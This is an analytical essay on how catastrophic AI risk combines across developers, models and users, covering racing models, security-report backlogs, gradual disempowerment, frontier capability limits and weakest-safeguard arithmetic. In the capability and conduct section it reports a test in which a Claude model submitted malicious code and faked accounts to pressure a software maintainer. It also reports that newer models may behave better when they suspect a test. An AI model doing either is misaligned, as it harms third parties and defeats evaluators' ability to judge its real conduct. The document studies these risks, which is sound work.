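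A commenter on Krueger's post objected to the idea that marginal risk is a simple share of the total. In the commenter's model, three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and any such AI has a 10% chance of being safe. The first one built decides the outcome, because a safe one would stop dangerous ones from appearing later. The chance that at least one developer succeeds is 1 − 0.2^3, or 99.2%, and the chance of doom is 90% of that, or 89.28%. With two developers, the chance of doom is 96% × 0.9, or 86.4%.

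A single developer would create a risk of 72%, while the third adds only 2.88 points, far less than a third of the total. More developers make it more likely that somebody builds the AI, but they don't give it more chances to go wrong, so the total can never exceed 90%. If the three developers' failures were independent, with a 72% chance each, the total would be about 98%.

Krueger accepted that his analysis had been too simple and replied that it works better when the risks are smaller. He also noted that a developer facing such a high risk of extinction would have little reason to go first, so the problem would be one of coordination rather than incentives. The commenter had conceded that the model ignores coordination, and that more developers make it more likely that one of them will break an agreement. The remaining disagreement is whether one AI would determine the outcome for all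 the others. Adding the risks is wrong if it would, but closer to the truth if several developers can run powerful models side by side for years, because each model is then a continuing source of risk.

### Models, copies or hours of use

The formula combines separate chances of catastrophe, but it isn't obvious which chances to include. Even the number of developers is uncertain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence. If each had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 52%, but most of those programmes would probably never have built anything powerful enough to cause one.

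Counting each copy of a model as a separate chance of disaster is even less accurate. The copies have the same trained parameters, so a dangerous goal in one is likely to be in all of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that shared models can produce correlated errors wherever people deploy them. A company may run a million copies of one model, and if each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%. For a flaw introduced in training, however, the million copies are closer to one chance than to a million independent ones.

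Some failures become more likely with more hours of use. For example, a model might behave well until it encounters a rare situation. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about accidents such as bad medical advice, where the risk probably grows with the number of people exposed. A second company's model increases the risk if it attracts new users, but total exposure may stay the same if it only takes users from the first.

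The NRC handles this by treating a generator's failure to start separately from its failure to keep running, because one depends on how often somebody switches it on and the other on how long it runs. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, makes much the same distinction for AI. "State hazard" comes from running a model at its current level of capability and accumulates with every month of use. A state hazard of 1% a month, for example, gives about an 11% chance of catastrophe over a year. "Step hazard" comes from training a more capable model, which may behave in ways nobody has seen before, and accumulates with each gain in capability.

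Counting risk model by model can therefore mislead a regulator. Suppose an upgrade carries a 5% risk because of its added capability, and the developer splits it into five releases that carry about 1% each. The total risk hardly changes, but each release looks five times safer than the single upgrade. Krueger also argues that a developer can reduce the marginal risk of each step by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. It would be better to count the risk from each gain in capability and each period of use, and to treat copies of a model as a single system unless they fail independently.

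### Near misses and races

So far, each developer's chance has stayed fixed whatever the others do. In practice, developers react to one another's accidents and progress.

A near miss could make the total risk lower than the formula predicts. Suppose ten developers each release a model, one after another. Each release has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 10% chance of causing a serious but non-catastrophic accident. If the first such accident leads all later developers to halve their risk of catastrophe, the total falls from 9.6% to about 7.9%. Even if they eliminated that risk, the total would be 6.3%, because the catastrophe might come before any warning.

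That reaction is far from certain. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers possible warnings, such as AI-caused pandemics and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and finds it quite plausible that none will lead to an adequate response. People could also take a near miss as evidence that the existing safeguards work.

Competition pushes the other way. A simple sum can be too low if assessors estimate each developer's risk as though it had no rivals, and the presence of rivals then makes every developer less careful. In the model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe, only the winning team's safety matters, as in the commenter's model. But teams can improve their chance of winning by skipping precautions. When no team knows how capable any team is, itself included, the chance of disaster is

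1 − μ/(en)

or zero if that is negative. Here n is the number of teams, μ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners, and e measures how much each team dislikes a rival's success. If μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If the teams' precautions stayed the same, the extra three would add nothing.

Adding competitors can also reduce the danger. Armstrong and colleagues find that this happens when each team knows only its own ability, and ability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

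Gan gets a similar increase from a more detailed model, in which companies divide their computing power between research, safety and customers. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing companies, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. These figures are illustrative, since Gan took the 75% as an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. But the model isolates the effect of racing by keeping the industry's risk at any given research effort the same, regardless of the number of companies. The risk rises only because each company puts more of its computing power into research, from 11% with two companies to 50% with three and 95% with four. With more rivals, a company has more to gain by getting ahead and bears a smaller share of the danger its own speed creates.

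*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further than Gan. In its model, a catastrophe would hurt every competitor equally, whoever caused it. The harm therefore cancels out when each competitor decides whether to wait, and the prospect of even an enormous catastrophe does not slow the race. Companies in Gan's model do take some account of the danger they add, but not enough.

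Gan also models a version where each company adds a fixed amount of hazard for a given research effort, which is closer to the ten outfalls. Companies may then slow down as rivals join, because each one's expected prize shrinks while it still bears the same share of the danger it creates. Total risk still rose in the cases Gan calculated, which ranged from one company to five.

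## When many AI systems strain one limited capacity

If each AI developer has a separate chance of causing a disaster, even the first adds to the total risk, whereas the lake could absorb the discharge from seven outfalls. Some AI risks may behave more like the lake if many systems draw on one limited capacity, such as programmers' ability to fix security flaws. Such risks most closely match what environmental regulators assess.

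### Three tests for a shared capacity

The comparison with the lake holds if three things are true:

- The systems act on the same receptor. Ten factories on ten different lakes would have killed no trout.
- Each use takes up some of the receptor's capacity. Phosphorus does this, but a rowing boat can cross the lake without leaving less of it for the next boat.
- The capacity recovers slowly compared with the pace of use. If a river flushed out the lake every night, only one day's phosphorus would matter.

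As an example with invented numbers, suppose a team of programmers can deal with 50 reports of security flaws a week. Several research groups use AI to search the team's software, and each sends 6 reports a week. With eight groups, the team receives 48 reports and keeps up. A ninth group brings the total to 54, and a backlog starts to grow. If R reports arrive each week and the team can deal with F of them, the backlog after t weeks is

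B = (R − F) × t

as long as R is larger than F. After a year there are 208 reports waiting, so a new one sits for about four weeks before anyone reads it, and an attacker who has found the same flaw has those four weeks to use it. If two groups then stopped, the team would need another 26 weeks to catch up. The ninth group's reports are as good as the first group's, and all nine groups are trying to help.

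### Security flaws and the people who fix them

Open-source software is under similar strain. Anyone can use and modify it, but it often depends on a few volunteer maintainers. The public catalogue of security flaws, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), grew very quickly in 2026. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for the year by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025.

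VulnCheck puts the share of flaws that attackers exploit at about 1.4% and describes it as stable. At a stable share, twice as many flaws still means twice as many exploited flaws, or roughly 1,400 instead of 670. Google's threat researchers count far fewer exploited flaws, but their number is rising too. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that they found 141 in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two-thirds in the monthly rate.

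Project Glasswing provides the best public record of the backlog. Under this programme, Anthropic gives outside organisations access to its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of those flaws. In early November the ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed, while Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

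Anthropic (2026) reports a higher figure, 629 fixes, on its own dashboard. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report, while the 217 include only flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger. He adds that VulnCheck, which publicised the lower figure, sells vulnerability data. Neither number includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and fix quietly.

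The backlog of unfixed reports tripled between 22 May and 2 November, from about 1,500 to about 4,460, although the share fixed doubled from 6% to 12%. In May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had fixed 97, according to a mailing-list post on Openwall (2026). By November the dashboard totals were 5,087 and 629. Over those months Anthropic sent about 150 reports a week, and maintainers fixed about 23. Some of the reports are probably wrong, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an independent check.

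Wrong reports take up maintainers' time as well. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 that curl had published by early November, 19 described no vulnerability, six described minor ones, and nine were still waiting for an assessment. Duplicates also take time, because when two models find the same flaw, the maintainer has to read both reports. Anthropic's ledger has 7,349 entries, and 1,654 of them are duplicates.

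The security reports reach the same maintainers, and each one takes some of their time. It is less clear that their capacity recovers slowly, because they can change their rules for accepting reports. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts, because of what it calls an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. That saves time, but attackers can read about those flaws before anyone has fixed them.

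A fix also protects nobody until people install it, and their capacity to do so is limited. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare old and new versions of a program, work out what the fix changed, and attack those who haven't installed it. Moody's found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026. More fixes therefore create more work for the people who install them and, if those people fall behind, give attackers more hints.

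### How much of the strain comes from AI

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck says that AI-assisted searching drives "a majority of what we're seeing". This is an informed judgement, but nobody seems to have counted. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a narrower count, crediting Anthropic with 442 of the year's CVE entries, or about 0.5%. Cornelißen attributes the rest of the AI-driven increase to many researchers and companies with their own AI tools. If that is right, each contributor can truthfully call its share negligible, as the developer of Eagle Terrace could. But many of them may be using the same few models, so the count doesn't show how much any one model adds to the load.

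The CVE total is also a poor measure of danger. Each entry records a flaw that somebody has found, and the flaw usually existed before then. Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding. In July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

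Reports of actual breaches are closer to a measure of harm. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, according to Nippon.com, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is at least seven times the earlier daily rate. AI may have played a part in many of these breaches, but the count can't show which ones would have happened without it. Most data breaches are also far too small to be catastrophes, so the increase is only weak evidence about catastrophic risk.

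### When defenders use AI too

Software maintainers can use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers do, whereas the lake can't treat its own water. In the backlog formula, AI can raise F as well as R. Once everyone has installed a fix, no attacker can exploit that flaw, whichever model they use.

There is good evidence that AI helps find vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted service that has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He credits this to the checks his service runs before reporting a flaw, rather than to a better model. The sample is small and he is describing his own product,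 but the result suggests that well-checked reports take much less of a maintainer's time.

Checking is slow, however. By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic says that human review limits the rate, and that it hasn't yet reported many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity. Its newer scanning service sends unchecked reports to projects that ask for them, which leaves the checking to the maintainers. Anthropic acknowledges in *OSS Scanner* that many projects are "already overwhelmed" and says it built the service for those that can keep up.

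Anthropic's *About this dashboard* says the company takes maintainers' existing volume of reports into account when it contacts them. This is a voluntary, informal cumulative assessment, in which a company considers the total load on the receptor (here, the maintainers) before adding to it. It does little good unless other companies and researchers do the same.

For now, AI seems to have raised R faster than F. This could reverse if models become reliable at checking reports and writing fixes, and more AI would then shorten maintainers' backlog. The growing number of duplicates may be an early sign that searchers are running out of easy flaws to find, but the trend is hard to read because Anthropic updates its ledger in irregular batches. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* tells security teams to expect far more pressure on their processes over roughly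 the next two years.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

Institutions may also have a limited capacity to absorb harm. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, through a long series of smaller harms. On this accumulative hypothesis, the harms gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with the more familiar decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligent AI causes the catastrophe abruptly, as in the standard example of an AI that takes over the world's resources to make paperclips.

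| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent AI | Many AI systems, each with limited effects |
| Spread | Quickly, through nearly all of society | Through particular clusters of institutions |
| Growth | Each gain in power helps the AI gain more | Harms in different clusters make one another worse |
| Self-correction | Nothing checks the AI's growing influence | Society gradually loses the ability to correct itself |

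Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a scenario set in 2040. By then, AI has flooded public debate with convincing fakes, eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and made surveillance routine. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse, and people who no longer trust what they read or hear resist efforts to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts turn into wars.

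The cyberattack is so dangerous because earlier events have already weakened society. Suppose there is a 10% chance of such an attack within ten years. If a healthy society would fail to recover from one attack in 50, the chance of catastrophe in that period is 0.2%. If a weakened society would fail to recover from one in five, the chance is 2%, ten times as high. The attackers are no more capable in the second case, so tests of how well a model can hack would not detect the increase.

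Kasirzadeh compares the buildup of AI risk to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor. But tonnes of carbon dioxide add up in one atmosphere, while fake videos and lost jobs have no common unit and affect society in different ways. They are more like warming and pesticide in the same pond, where the combined effect depends on how the stressors interact. Kasirzadeh also leaves locating the critical thresholds to other work, so nobody can say how much of society's resilience is left.

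One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic supports the point about speed but is weak evidence for irreversible collapse, since societies survived it. Another objection is that such a complicated process is impossible to track. Kasirzadeh answers that people could monitor for early warning signs and use simulations to refine the hypothesis, but acknowledges that both methods need much more development.

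### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a more specific capacity that AI might use up, people's influence over the institutions they live under. David Krueger, who made the argument about careless virus laboratories, is a co-author.

They argue that institutions serve people's interests partly because people deliberately influence them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. In the United States, pay for labour equals about 60% of economic output, and consumer spending equals about 70%. If AI does the work instead, workers earn less and have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what they want. A government that relies on taxes on AI profits has less reason to give its citizens a say.

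People could lose control of the economy without any AI system plotting against them. A company that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to automate a little more. Companies that profit from AI can also spend money to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further automation. In the milder outcome, people remain well off but have little say in where the economy goes. In the worse one, they struggle to meet their basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

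This argument fits the three tests better than Kasirzadeh's does. Every automated job takes away a little of the same thing, institutions' need for people. Recovery would probably be slow, because people stop training for work they expect AI to do, which soon leaves fewer people who could take the jobs back. But the argument lacks evidence that the decline has started. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that labour's share of American output has been remarkably stable for over a century.

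They also consider the objection that earlier technologies mostly made people better off. They answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to more complex ones, while AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work. To the objection that people would notice and stop it, they reply that the decline of each safeguard puts pressure on the others. Voters might want to protect jobs, for example, but the companies replacing workers would have growing influence over politics.

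Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this unconvincing and makes the same complaint about Kasirzadeh. Jedlička argues that both accounts include only feedback that makes things worse, and that in both, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People might instead organise, and their resistance could redirect or reverse the process. It could also lead to major conflict. Jedlička suggests that the expectation of advanced AI might cause upheaval before the technology arrives, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank.

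Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance at some length before arguing that it may fail. But neither account estimates how strong the resistance would be, which determines how quickly the capacity recovers. If people can restore their influence as fast as AI erodes it, the losses do not accumulate.

### Which routes to catastrophe pass the tests

Large cyberattacks pass in part. Different AI systems do add to the load on the same maintainers, and every report takes time to check. Whether the backlog lasts depends on how soon AI gets better at fixing flaws. Even a long backlog is only a contributing cause, since somebody still has to carry out the attack. (Which models attackers would choose for this is a separate matter.)

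The slow erosion of institutions could pass all three tests, but nobody has measured the capacity or how much each use of AI takes from it. Testing models before release is unlikely to help. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk with no single responsible agent or defining event, and concludes that much of the work of managing it would have to happen later, as society adopts AI.

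The risk from biological weapons mostly doesn't come from many AI systems straining one limited capacity. When one model explains how to make a pathogen, it doesn't use up anything another model would need to do the same. Outbreaks would strain hospitals and vaccine makers, so a second attack soon after the first could do more damage, but one successful attack might already be a catastrophe. Sudden loss of control doesn't fit this pattern either, because one escaped system could be enough to cause a catastrophe. The staff who supervise AI systems may have limited time for the models within their own company, but another company's models don't take up that time.

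Where the tests hold, the load depends on how much people use AI, and the number of models matters only if it changes that. Workers lose about the same amount of influence whether a company automates a thousand jobs with one model or splits them between two.

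## When the most capable model sets the risk

Some catastrophes may depend less on how much people use AI than on whether any model can do one very difficult task. If only the leading model has the skills needed to design a new pathogen, a weaker model adds nothing to the chance that someone designs one, however many people use it. The total risk is then the risk from the most capable model, whereas even the smallest outfall adds phosphorus to a lake.

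### Five releases and three records

Suppose a test scores models on how much they could help someone design a pathogen, and the danger rises with the best score available. Companies release five models, one after another, which score 40, 55, 50, 60 and 58. If s_i is the score of model i, the danger after n releases depends on

M_n = max(s_1, s_2, …, s_n)

and release n raises it by max(0, s_n − M_(n−1)).

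| Release | Score | Highest score so far | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Second | 55 | 55 | 15 |
| Third | 50 | 55 | 0 |
| Fourth | 60 | 60 | 5 |
| Fifth | 58 | 60 | 0 |

The total changes only when a release scores higher than every earlier one. A regulator who added up the scores would get 263 and think that the fifth release had made things much worse. Ecologists' dominance model has the same form. Because the total equals the largest single contribution, Price and Han's ratio of the two would be exactly 1.

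The danger might also jump at one level instead of rising steadily. Suppose that designing the pathogen requires a score of 57. The first three releases then add no risk, and the fourth makes the attack possible. The fifth could also help, but its marginal risk is zero while the fourth is available, because an attacker needs only one such model. If the fourth model's developer withdrew it, attackers could switch to the fifth.

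Loss of control follows the maximum rule less closely, because the rule fits only while only one model is capable enough to escape human control. If any model that scores 57 or more might escape, the fourth and fifth models each have a chance of escaping, and those chances combine much as separate developers' chances do.

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) fits the rule well. It concerns models that could replace the scarce experts, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. A team without such an expert gains little from one model, or even ten, that can't do the expert's job.

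### Laws and policies that follow the leader

The definitions in the European Union's AI Act, which *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines in detail, come close to the maximum rule. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Under Article 3(65), a risk counts as systemic only if it comes specifically from capabilities at that level. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through products built on the models. Only developers of models with systemic risk have substantial duties to manage it.

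On a literal reading, the model that scored 55 would have high-impact capabilities until the model that scored 60 overtook it, and would then lose them without having changed. Hacker and colleagues call this a moving target problem. The maximum rule partly justifies dropping the weaker model, because an attacker who can use the stronger one no longer needs it. But this holds only if the stronger model is as easy to get and misuse as the weaker one.

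In practice, the Act also uses a fixed amount of training compute as a proxy for capability. Article 51 presumes high-impact capabilities in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and many models on the market exceed that whether or not they were ever the most capable. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26, which can miss models that do advance the frontier. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

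Anthropic applies the maximum rule to its own releases. Version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, requires a report on all its public models every three to six months. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. If all five releases had been Anthropic's and "significantly" had meant five points, it would have had to publish separate analyses of the three record-setters but could have left the other two for the next regular report.

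A company could try to avoid this trigger by improving in steps of four points. The wording partly prevents that, because the comparison is with models that Anthropic has analysed, not just the latest one. If the last analysed model scored 60, a model that scored 64 might escape analysis, but a later one that scored 68 would count as an eight-point improvement.

Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, uses its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform to measure the dangerous capabilities and safeguards of models from 15 developers, including how often the models refuse harmful requests. It combines the results into a risk index for each of four areas and records the highest index that any model has reached so far. In the year before its first report, which covered the third quarter of 2025, this maximum rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks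 and 50% for loss of control.

Because the index accounts for safeguards as well as capability, the most capable model doesn't necessarily have the highest risk index. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 had the top score on a test of understanding DNA and protein sequences, yet the indices of the GPT models stayed low in all four areas. The index rose and then fell for models from several Chinese developers. A cumulative maximum would stay at the peak, which is right while people can still use the riskier versions but overstates the risk once they can't.

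The highest score is also sensitive to measurement error. Suppose ten models have the same true score of 60, and the test's errors have a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of the ten results will average about 64.6, so a regulator who tests more models may find a new record even if no model has improved.

### Proposals to limit the frontier

If the most capable model sets the total risk, the obvious remedy is to limit its capability. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed such limits on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, which could be loosened as safety methods improve. A company would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*,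 notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

The education technologist Stephen Downes (2026) says in *People must remain in control of the future* that this amounts to having no limits. That seems harsh for an opening proposal, but the lack of an enforcer is a serious gap because, under the maximum rule, one company that exceeds the limit raises the total risk for everyone, even if all the others comply.

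OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had put forward eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave probability p_i to the word that actually came next at each point in a text of N words, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_N) / N

A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one half would score 0.69, and one that always gave it a quarter would score 1.39, so lower scores are better. (Real models predict tokens, which are often parts of words.) On OpenAI's main evaluation data, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Later models have scored below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

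Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures and three objections to using the measure as a limit, which appear in a Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). He argued that perplexity reflects only pretraining, the first stage of training, and misses what a model gains from the reinforcement learning that follows. He also argued that developers can shift the number by changing how they train a model or set up the test, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

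The first objection is especially awkward for a maximum rule, because two measures can rank the same models differently. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.876, which is better than the roughly 0.902 of its o3 model because lower is better. But on an index of overall capability, o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 only 137. A log-perplexity limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Companies also measure perplexity on their own data, so nobody can yet compare their figures directly to find the industry's leader.

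A limit might still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. At a given perplexity, their capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). At that pace, a year's progress would take nearly two years. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. Developers who could no longer improve pretraining would probably put more effort into other methods, which would reduce the slowdown.

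Anthropic has meanwhile slowed part of its own work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued for slowing capability gains so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In *AI*, Parekh (2026) reports that the company has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. But the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

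The maximum rule suggests one reason why a delay of six weeks might achieve so little. If the leading company waits D weeks and its nearest rival is g weeks behind, the frontier moves back by the smaller of the two, min(D, g). With a rival two weeks behind, a six-week delay gains two weeks. If the company that waits isn't in the lead, it gains nothing. (A company may also make up some of the lost time later.)

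The same limit applies to countries. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. The group wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Both sides assume that whoever keeps developing AI will set the frontier. They disagree about whether China would agree to stop and how long it would take to make AI safe.

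### Capability and conduct

The case for limiting the frontier is strongest if limited capability is the main thing keeping today's models from causing a catastrophe. There is some evidence that it is, at least for models that act against people's wishes. In October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and not because of safeguards or training. It considered Anthropic's evidence far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

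If METR is right, a more capable model could remove the main source of safety, even if its developer changed nothing else. It may also be hard to tell when that has happened. In November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

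Risk doesn't always rise with capability, if a test result from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, holds up. In July 2026 the institute ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its usual safeguards against hacking. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, though the institute says no harm resulted. In later runs of the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often, even though newer models are usually more capable.

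But the newer models also said more often that they were being tested, and they may have behaved better for that reason. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an older model attacks in 10% of cases and succeeds in 1% of its attacks, for an overall chance of 0.1%. A newer model attacks in only 2% of cases but succeeds in 4% of its attacks, for an overall chance of 0.08%. The newer model looks slightly safer. But if it attacks as often as the older one when it doesn't suspect a test, its overall chance is 0.4%, four times the older model's.

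The two findings are compatible. While a model has almost no chance of success, its willingness to attack matters little, and METR's explanation for the low risk holds. As the chance of success grows, the model's conduct matters more, and the most capable model may no longer be the most dangerous. The institute's evidence on conduct comes from one company's models in one scenario, so it is a weak reason to stop monitoring the most capable models.

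### Weaker models with many users

Hacker and colleagues argue that less advanced models can also do systemic harm if many people or institutions use them. Their examples include image generators that produce sexualised fakes of real people. Discrimination and false information can also come from models of any capability. But on the reading of the AI Act that they think prevails, a risk counts as systemic only if it is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others. Even a high risk doesn't count if older models are about as dangerous.

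Suppose people ask a weak model 100 million medical questions a year, and it gives a harmful answer to one in 1,000. They ask a stronger model 10 million, and it gives a harmful answer to one in 10,000. The weak model gives 100,000 harmful answers a year and the stronger model gives 1,000, so a regulator who examined only the stronger model would miss 99% of the harmful answers.

For harms like these, the number of users is a better guide than capability. The EU's Digital Services Act already regulates online platforms and search engines this way, with stricter duties for those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The risks it covers include harm to elections and public debate, which is closer to the slow erosion of institutions than to a biological attack.

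The objection is therefore strong against a general maximum rule but weaker against one that covers only sudden catastrophes. Most of the harms that Hacker and colleagues describe are serious but not catastrophic on the scale of thousands of deaths, and a model that can't help design a pathogen still can't when a million people use it. Hacker and colleagues also accept that a law may have practical reasons to put its heaviest duties on the most capable models, such as sparing small companies the cost. But they want the Act to state those limits separately, so that nobody takes a model's exemption as evidence that it is safe.

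## When the least safeguarded model sets the risk

In the pathogen example, the model that scored 60 set the total risk because attackers could use all of its capabilities. If that model's safeguards block nearly every dangerous request, a weaker model that blocks few may be more useful to an attacker. The total risk from misuse could then depend on the developer with the weakest safeguards, and more careful developers could do little to reduce it.

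### The attacker's choice

Suppose an attacker can use any model on the market and picks the one that helps most. Let c_i be the capability of model i, and g_i the share of its dangerous help that the safeguards let through. The help that the attacker can actually use is roughly

u_i = c_i × g_i

and the danger to the public depends on the best offer available:

U = max(u_1, u_2, …, u_n)

In an example with invented numbers, a frontier model could give an attacker 100 units of dangerous help, but its safeguards let through only 5%. An older open-weight model could give only 60 units but lets through 90%. The attacker can get 5 units from the frontier model and 54 from the older one, so the attacker picks the older one.

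| What the frontier company does | Frontier model | Open-weight model | Attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 × 0.05 = 5 | 60 × 0.9 = 54 | 54 |
| Tightens its safeguards | 100 × 0.01 = 1 | 54 | 54 |
| Loosens them by a lot | 100 × 0.5 = 50 | 54 | 54 |
| Loosens them a little further | 100 × 0.6 = 60 | 54 | 60 |

Tightening or loosening the frontier model's safeguards doesn't change the risk as long as they let through no more than 54%, because attackers use the open-weight model instead. Above 54%, the frontier model becomes the attacker's best choice. Adding a second open-weight model identical to the first would also leave the risk unchanged.

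The model with the weakest safeguards doesn't always set the total risk. A model with a capability of 10 and no safeguards offers only 10 units of help, so nobody would choose it. If all developers had equally good safeguards, attackers would pick the most capable model. The rule also applies only to misuse, not to loss of control.

### Weakest links and best shots

Economists have studied similar arithmetic for decades in their work on public goods, which are things people benefit from whether or not they helped to provide them, such as flood protection. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had traditionally taken the amount of a public good to be the sum of everyone's contributions. He described two alternatives, the weakest-link rule, under which the smallest contribution sets the amount, and the best-shot rule, under which the largest does.

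Suppose three neighbours contribute 5, 3 and 1.

| Rule | Amount available | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Summation | 9 | Hours that volunteers spend fixing software |
| Weakest link | 1 | A sea wall on which each neighbour maintains one stretch |
| Best shot | 5 | A search for a cure, where only the best one matters |

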